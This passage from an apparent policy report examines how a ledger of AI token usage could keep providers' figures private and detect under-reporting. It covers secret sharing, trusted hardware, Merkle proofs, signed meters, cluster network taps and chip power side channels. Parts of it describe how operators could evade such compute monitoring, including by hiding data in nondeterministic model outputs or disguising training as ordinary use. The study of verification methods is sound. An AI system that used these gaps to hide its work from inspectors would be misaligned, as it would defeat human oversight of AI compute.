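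Reducing the average noise to 5 billion would require an ε of 20. The factor e<sup>20</sup> is about 485 million, so the guarantee would no longer protect anyone. Averaging a month of noisy totals would give a better estimate, but the privacy losses add up, so 30 days at an ε of 1 amount to an ε of 30.

Adding noise works well for hiding one customer in a national total. Suppose American businesses use 100 trillion tokens a day, and the ledger counts at most 100 billion for any one customer. With ε at 1, the noise would average 100 billion tokens in size, or 0.1% of the total. The limit would understate use by the largest customers, which matters less for a statistic than for a cap. Noise would work poorly for hiding a whole developer, because hiding one with half the market would take noise about as large as its own sales.

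The Massachusetts platform adds a small amount of noise to its results. Varia calls the data very accurate, though his team is looking for ways to reduce the distortion. The Estonian researchers added no noise because they wanted the most accurate results possible. They relied on other checks on what the analysts could publish.

Noise and secret sharing solve different problems. Noise protects the published figure, but it doesn't stop whoever calculates that figure from reading the inputs. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a design for running AI models on many owners' machines, similarly notes that differential privacy doesn't automatically keep prompts private. A quarterly ledger would probably use both noise and secret sharing.

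### Trusted execution environments

Providers could instead send their figures to one machine with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot look inside. Before sending anything, A requests an attestation from the chip, a signed statement of which program is running in the sealed area. If it is the agreed program, which adds the figures and reports only "over" or "under", A encrypts its figure of 70 billion so that only the sealed area can decrypt it.

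| | Secure multiparty computation | Trusted execution environment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast for sums, much slower for matching and comparison | Close to ordinary computing |
| Who must be trusted | At least one of the three server operators, in the example | The chip's maker, the program's authors and whoever has physical access to the machine |
| Known weaknesses | Operators can collude without leaving a trace; simple versions don't catch a server that cheats | Timing, power use or memory traffic can leak secrets; attackers can tamper with the hardware or steal signing keys |
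| Protection against subtraction | None | None |

A sealed processor's speed makes it attractive for a ledger that has to match many customers or react within minutes. But one flaw in a chip design can expose everyone's figures at once, and researchers have found such flaws repeatedly. Physical access is a particular worry if a cloud provider hosts the machine, since the provider may compete with the companies whose figures are inside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation that cloud providers sell today and what could withstand a state with physical access to the machine.

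The two methods also work together. If each of the three servers ran inside a sealed area on a different maker's chip, a thief would have to break all three designs or corrupt all three operators.

### Early uses in AI oversight

AI oversight has so far used these methods mainly to test models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. The Institute didn't want Anthropic to see its sensitive biology questions, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its model, so they put the questions and the model inside a sealed area and ran the test there. The test took less than two hours once everything was in place.

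The trial shows that a government body and a developer can agree on a program and run it on data that each keeps secret from the other. A ledger would need much less computing power, because adding up a few thousand numbers is trivial compared with running a large model. But it would be harder to arrange, because several competitors would have to agree on the program, rather than just one company and one agency.

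Ansari found that, as of May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon did not offer their models through a sealed area that customers can check, although Google and Amazon rent out the underlying technology. Ansari expects that offering models this way would take two or three years, and attributes the delay to the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology. A ledger could avoid that wait, because only the program that adds the figures has to run in a sealed area.

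In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed privacy-preserving monitoring of computing workloads among the options for governments, and urged more research on it. Later projects have dealt with tests of models and proofs about individual computations. None has totalled customers' use across competing providers, so the best evidence that an AI ledger could work this way still comes from computations on wage, tax and DNA data.

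### Whether a share counts as disclosure

It is unclear whether A discloses anything about the firm by sending the number 385 to server 3. Mathematically, the number contains no information about the firm's use, but lawyers may still consider what the three operators could do together, the label attached to the number, or the result.

In the US, the question matters only if a government agency runs a server, because the Stored Communications Act already lets A send its figures openly to private operators. A could argue that a random number isn't information about a customer. But if the number arrived with the firm's name, the agency would learn that the firm was A's customer. It would also learn from the final answer, which comes from A's records, whether the firm was over the cap. So even with secret sharing, an agency would probably still need the statute.

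In Europe, data protection law doesn't cover the firm's totals, so the doubt concerns consumers and sole traders. Before the GDPR, Estonia's data protection authority told the researchers that they weren't processing personal data and needed no permission. Legal scholars at the University of Göttingen later agreed about that study, also before the GDPR, but declined to give general guidance because each project must ensure that its results don't identify anyone.

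Other authorities have been more cautious. The EU's cybersecurity agency classified multiparty computation as an advanced form of pseudonymisation in 2021, according to IAPP's *Multiparty computation as supplementary measure and potential data anonymization tool*. That classification suggests that shares of a person's record can still be personal data. One server operator who can't identify anyone alone would probably pass the test for coded data in *EDPS v SRB*. Three operators who could combine their shares might not, so a contract forbidding them to combine shares would matter legally as well as practically.

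Companies that sell privacy software disagree about whether shares can lawfully be sent abroad. Inpher, which sells multiparty computation, told Europe's data protection board that the board's draft recommendations accepted split processing as a valid safeguard for transfers. Immuta's *The Technical Fix for International Data Transfers* (2023) argues that the technique doesn't easily make it lawful for the foreign recipient to analyse the data. The disagreement is partly about what the recipient does. A transfer is easier to justify if a server in Virginia only adds random-looking numbers than if an American analyst receives detailed results about Europeans.

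Wiewiórowski considers it unsettled who is legally responsible when nobody can see the data, and whether the results are personal data. The data protection board was still preparing new guidelines in December 2025, when it held a stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation. Until the board settles these questions, a careful provider would tell its users about the ledger and have a legal basis for contributing. When Mozilla tested a system based on the Distributed Aggregation Protocol to measure advertising in its Firefox browser in 2024, the campaign group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that Mozilla had switched the system on without asking users.

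Secret sharing does more to ease the commercial objections. B can argue that it has kept its trade secret, because no one who received a share can read its sales. A confidentiality clause that bans disclosure is less likely to cover a random number than a token count, though a clause that also restricts how B uses the firm's information could still apply. For antitrust purposes, the method removes the risk that the keeper leaks one supplier's figures to another. Suppliers still learn the same things from the result, and the method is no defence if they agree to cap sales.

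A court could undo the protection by ordering all three operators to hand over their shares. Deleting the shares as soon as the servers have published the day's answers would limit what a court could obtain, and placing the servers in different countries would make it harder for one court to compel all three operators. However, the Estonian study found that distance between servers slows the calculation.

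## Checking that the reported figures are complete and true

Three servers can add the suppliers' shares correctly and still get the wrong total if developer B entered 10 billion tokens instead of 50 billion. An agency or a trustee that adds up openly reported figures has the same problem.

The figures can be wrong or incomplete in three ways. A provider can make an honest mistake, such as counting cached tokens twice. It can also under-report on purpose. If B hides 40 billion of the firm's tokens, the firm's recorded total drops from 140 billion to 100 billion, which keeps it within the cap and lets B keep all its sales. Finally, some use doesn't go through any contributor, as when the firm runs an open-weight model on its own chips. Checking providers' reports won't reveal this use, because no provider has reported anything false.

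### Reports from both sides

Double reporting inflated derivatives totals, but it also lets regulators check one party's report against the other's. The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) has both parties report a contract to a trade repository to allow this check. The repositories first try to pair the two reports using the contract's number and the parties' identifiers, then try to match the details.

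The results have often been poor. In February 2019 the average pairing rate was 86% and the average matching rate was 40%, according to figures that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) released to Wilkes (2019) in *Pairing and matching rates EMIR*. ESMA didn't say which details had to agree, or whether the 40% was a share of all reports or only of the paired ones. In either case, more than half of the paired reports disagreed on at least one of the details compared.

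Other figures are hard to compare with these. Cappitech, which sells reporting software, summarised an ESMA report that put pairing at around 60%, up from below 50% before Brexit. ESMA's explanations for unpaired reports included parties that had not agreed on a shared contract number, parties that reported too much or too little, and counterparties identified wrongly. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* called the reconciliation rate unsatisfactory and found that a high percentage of derivatives still went unreported.

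Stricter reporting formats took effect in 2024. A-Team Insight reports that about 20% of submissions initially failed checks on individual fields, falling to between 1% and 2.5% over the first year. Discrepancies between the two sides' reports started at 33.91%. ESMA's latest annual report notes further progress, but DTCC's *ESMA Data Quality Report Raises the Bar* still lists pairing and matching among the critical weaknesses it draws from that report. Two firms can fill in every field a format requires and still fill them in differently.

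An AI ledger should do better, because each entry has only one quantity to compare, but some mismatches would remain. If B's day ends at midnight in California and the firm's ends at midnight in Dublin, their daily counts will differ even if both are right, so the keeper would have to compare longer periods or set a single time zone. If 5,000 customers produced 20,000 entries a day and 10% of them didn't match, the keeper would have 2,000 mismatches to investigate each day, and B's deliberate mismatch would be hard to find among them.

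The customer's figure may also not be independent, because the firm will often copy its token count from B's usage page. A match then proves only that the firm copied correctly. The firm could count tokens with its own software, but it can't count the reasoning tokens that B bills for and never shows.

Even with an independent count, the check depends on what the two sides want:

| B reports | The firm reports | What the keeper finds |
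|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 50 billion | A match, and both are right |
| 50 million, by mistake | 50 billion | A mismatch |
| 10 billion, on purpose | 50 billion | A mismatch |
| 10 billion, on purpose | 10 billion, on purpose | A match, and both are wrong |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing to compare |

Under a cap, the cases in the last two rows are the likely ones, because B wants to sell the tokens and the firm wants to use them. Two-sided reporting is therefore good at finding mistakes but poor at detecting collusion.

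A third company could help settle which report is right. Cloud P pays developer A for each token it resells, so A has a financial reason to notice if P's count is too low. But A can check only P's total sales, not the firm's 30 billion tokens, unless the contract gives A a breakdown by customer. A cloud that rents chips to B could compare B's reported total with the computing power B used. But if B sells 4 trillion tokens a day, the missing 40 billion are 1% of its sales, far less than the error in any estimate of how heavily its chips were used.

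### A total that customers can check

A failing cryptocurrency exchange can look solvent by understating how much it owes its depositors. Proof of liabilities lets customers catch this. The exchange publishes the total it owes them and a code that commits it to every balance in that total, and each customer can check that their own balance is included.

The code usually comes from a Merkle tree. As *Efficient and Universal Merkle Tree Inclusion Proofs via OR Aggregation* (2024) explains, each leaf of the tree holds the hash of one piece of data, and each node above holds a hash of the two below it, up to a single hash at the root. For a ledger, each node also needs a sum. Suppose B has four customers:

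| Node | Billions of tokens | What its hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | 50 | The firm's account number and its 50 |
| Second customer | 30 | Its account number and its 30 |
| Third customer | 12 | Its account number and its 12 |
| Fourth customer | 8 | Its account number and its 8 |
| Left branch | 80 | The first two customers' figures and hashes |
| Right branch | 20 | The last two customers' figures and hashes |
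| Root | 100 | Both branches' figures and hashes |

B publishes the root's figure of 100 and its hash, then sends the firm the figures and hashes of the second customer and the right branch. The firm hashes its own 50, adds the second customer's 30 to get 80, and adds the right branch's 20 to get 100, calculating the hash at each step. If the last hash matches the published one, B's total includes the firm's 50 billion. With a million customers, the firm would need only about 20 such pairs of figures and hashes.

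Suppose B enters 0 for the firm. The left branch becomes 30, the root becomes 50, and its hash changes. When the firm starts from its true figure of 50, it can't reach the published hash, and B can't find false figures for the other nodes that would produce it. If B instead sends a proof that starts from 0, the firm can compare that figure with its bill. Everyone must see the same root, or B could show one root to the firm and another to the keeper.

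A carelessly designed tree can understate the total even when every customer checks. If the left branch's hash covers only the sum of its two figures and the two customers' hashes, B could set that sum at 50 billion, tell the firm that the second customer used 0, and tell the second customer that the firm used 20 billion. Both would get 50 billion, and the total would omit 30 billion tokens. If the tree allows negative entries, B could also add a fake customer with −30 billion tokens, which would lower the total by the same amount.

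The tree as drawn also shows the firm how much its neighbour used. *Transparent Electricity Pricing with Privacy*, a 2021 design for electricity retailers, avoids this by storing a commitment at each node instead of a readable figure. These commitments can be added together without being opened. In each period, the retailer sends every customer proof that its entry is included and that the sum lies within an allowed range. AI use is metered and billed in much the same way, so this is a closer model for a ledger than a cryptocurrency exchange is.

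*LPOR* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It notes that outsiders can't recalculate an exchange's total from hashes alone, and proposes that the exchange publish every balance under a code so that anyone can add them up. B would then have to publish the size of every account it has, and rivals could probably guess who held the largest ones.

Whichever version B uses, somebody has to look. If a fraction *q* of customers check their entries and B leaves out *k* customers at random, the chance that at least one notices is

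1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 5% of customers check, B has a 64% chance of getting caught when it leaves out 20 customers, but only a 5% chance when it leaves out one. B also wouldn't choose whom to leave out at random. An exchange's customer has money at stake and wants its balance on the list, but the firm wants its entry to disappear, so it would either not check or not report the omission. The other three customers' proofs would still work.

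The method suits quarterly statistics better because customers gain nothing from an omission in them, though they also have little reason to spend time checking. It also doesn't stop a provider from inventing customers. An exchange doesn't want to exaggerate its debts, but a developer about to sell shares might want the published statistics to overstate how much its models are used.

### Meters and network taps

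The checks described so far rely on people to report or complain. A signed meter instead counts tokens as the model processes them and signs each reading with a secret key. If B later changes a reading from 50 billion tokens to 10 billion, the signature no longer matches. Running the meter in a trusted execution environment would let outsiders confirm which program did the counting. But B could route the firm's requests around the meter, so an inspector also has to know that nothing entered or left the computing cluster uncounted.

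Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in April, propose a way to establish this. They had international agreements in mind, in which the operator of a cluster and the inspector don't trust each other. All traffic between the cluster and the outside world would pass through a gateway device that works as follows:

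1. The device overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that the operator and the inspector generate together. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing can't carry a message either.
2. It hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator keeps the contents.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes. The operator must send the matching prompts and replies to a secure facility, which reruns the model and checks that it gets the same output and the same hash. The inspector never reads the text.

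Passive splitters divide the light in the optical cables, so each side gets its own copy of what the other's equipment sends. Neither side therefore has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

The inspector needs to test relatively few hashes. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random tests have a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 tests would detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, however much traffic there is. Their example is a cluster of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, or about 17 trillion tokens a day in total. If all of the firm's 50 billion tokens passed through this cluster and had false records, they would make up about 0.3% of the traffic, and 1,000 tests would have a 94% chance of finding a false record.

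The operator of that cluster would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues price the hard drives at €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data center. That assumes a very wasteful format in which every token is sent in its own 200-byte wrapper, so the true figure could be far lower. The estimate excludes the inspector's own storage, the facility for rerunning the work and the guards around the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

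Hashing alone would not keep short replies secret. A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so an inspector could hash every token and identify any one-token reply by comparing hashes. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

The design works only if somebody watches the building, because a single hidden cable or radio would defeat it. Companies already sell most of the parts, but nobody has yet built or tested the whole device. The largest remaining leak is in the model's replies. Rerunning a model doesn't always give exactly the same text, and the operator can hide information in the differences. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of about 40 million bits a second. At 17 bits per token, that could carry about 200 billion tokens a day, more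 than the firm's entire use. To reach that rate, the operator would need control of every reply and spare computing power for the hidden work. The maximum falls as developers learn to make models' output exactly repeatable.

A customer ledger would also need proof of whom each request was run for, which the design doesn't provide. Rerunning a request proves only that the cluster did the work. B could declare all 50 billion tokens and credit 40 billion of them to a customer that doesn't exist. To prevent that, the hashed records would have to include an account number that someone had linked to a real company.

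Other researchers measure the chips themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip. From these recordings, their classifier distinguished between training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. A detector prepared for disguises other than the one being tested caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases.

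*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a stricter approach. An inspector records the electrical signature of the operator's declared work and looks for departures from it, such as training that uses a declared service's spare capacity. This would be harder to evade, because hidden work has to look like the declared work, not just unlike training. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* studies a simpler measure, slow data links between chips, which would let a cluster run finished models but not train them.

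These methods could help expose sales that a developer hides in a ledger by calling them research. If the developer uses one pool of chips for both research and customers, power readings might reveal the false label when the research was supposed to be training. The methods can't count tokens or tell one customer from another, and they work only on chips that an inspector can reach. Cankaya and colleagues also leave undeclared computing power elsewhere out of their design.

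### Auditors and the White House accord

Unlike a meter, a human auditor can ask questions, such as why B's sales to the firm fell by four fifths while the firm's payments stayed the same. An auditor who starts from B's ledger entries and checks them against the bills can find wrong entries but not missing ones. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from records B didn't prepare for the ledger, such as bank receipts or server logs, and look for the matching entries.

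A useful first check is to compare the reported tokens with B's income. At Anthropic's October price, the tokens that B hid would bring in about $8.9 million a year. B would have to hide that income from its financial auditors too, or explain why the firm paid five times the usual price per reported token. B could avoid this check by giving the tokens away with another product.

The auditor could also make test purchases. Buying 6 billion tokens in a day would cost about $3,700 at that price, and should produce a ledger entry if the reporting floor is 5 billion. If no entry appears, B's reporting is broken or dishonest. But a developer that cheats only for its favourite customers would pass this test.

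The six companies that signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026, have promised to hire outside auditors, but those auditors would not check figures on model use. The accord commits the companies to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended." The controls concern models' abilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and whether models break into other systems.

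The deadlines for hiring the auditor (December 31) and setting minimum standards (January 31, 2027) come from a December 3 meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. According to CNA (2026), the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". By the end of December, the companies are also to form the internal team and announce how they will put the controls in place. They aim to have the board committee meet and review compliance by the end of January.

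None of these published terms covers usage figures. An auditor might look at how a company detects suspicious accounts, since that is part of monitoring, but no term requires the auditor to confirm how many tokens a customer used or to compare one company's customers with another's. The accord also sets no single method or common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors could count in six different ways.

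The promises are also voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report calling the accord nonbinding, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no regulatory requirement. State law may matter more. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares the accord's auditors with new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, and mentions that Illinois now requires safety audits. Validated auditors would be useful to a ledger even if their first job did not involve usage, because few firms know how AI companies' systems work.

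### Which checks suit which keeper

A government can make the most use of two-sided reporting, because it can order both the firm and its suppliers to report and punish either for lying. If it suspects they are lying together, it can seek their payment records and question their staff. It has less power when the customer is abroad. Network taps make sense between governments that don't trust each other's inspectors, but a domestic agency could simply send an auditor to B's offices.

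A trustee has only the powers its contracts give it, so it should insist on the right to audit, make test purchases, and see billing records as well as the figures prepared for the ledger. Proof of liabilities would suit a trustee that publishes statistics, particularly if it chose customers at random each quarter and asked them to check their entries. For a cap, a trustee would depend heavily on its auditors because it couldn't force the firm to hand over a bill.

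A cryptographic design needs the most extra checks, because nobody can see the figures to notice a mistake. Range proofs like Prio's would catch the largest errors, and the servers can also run the two-sided check in secret. The firm would split its own count for each supplier into shares, and the servers would reveal only whether that count agreed with the supplier's. For 5,000 customers, this would add 20,000 comparisons a day to the 5,000 needed for the cap.

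To catch deliberate under-reporting, each provider could publish a commitment to its figures before splitting them into shares, and the servers could check that the shares match the commitment. B's auditor could later open B's commitment and compare the figures with B's bills and bank receipts. The auditor would see only what B sold, and if A hired a different firm, no auditor would hold both companies' figures for the same customer.
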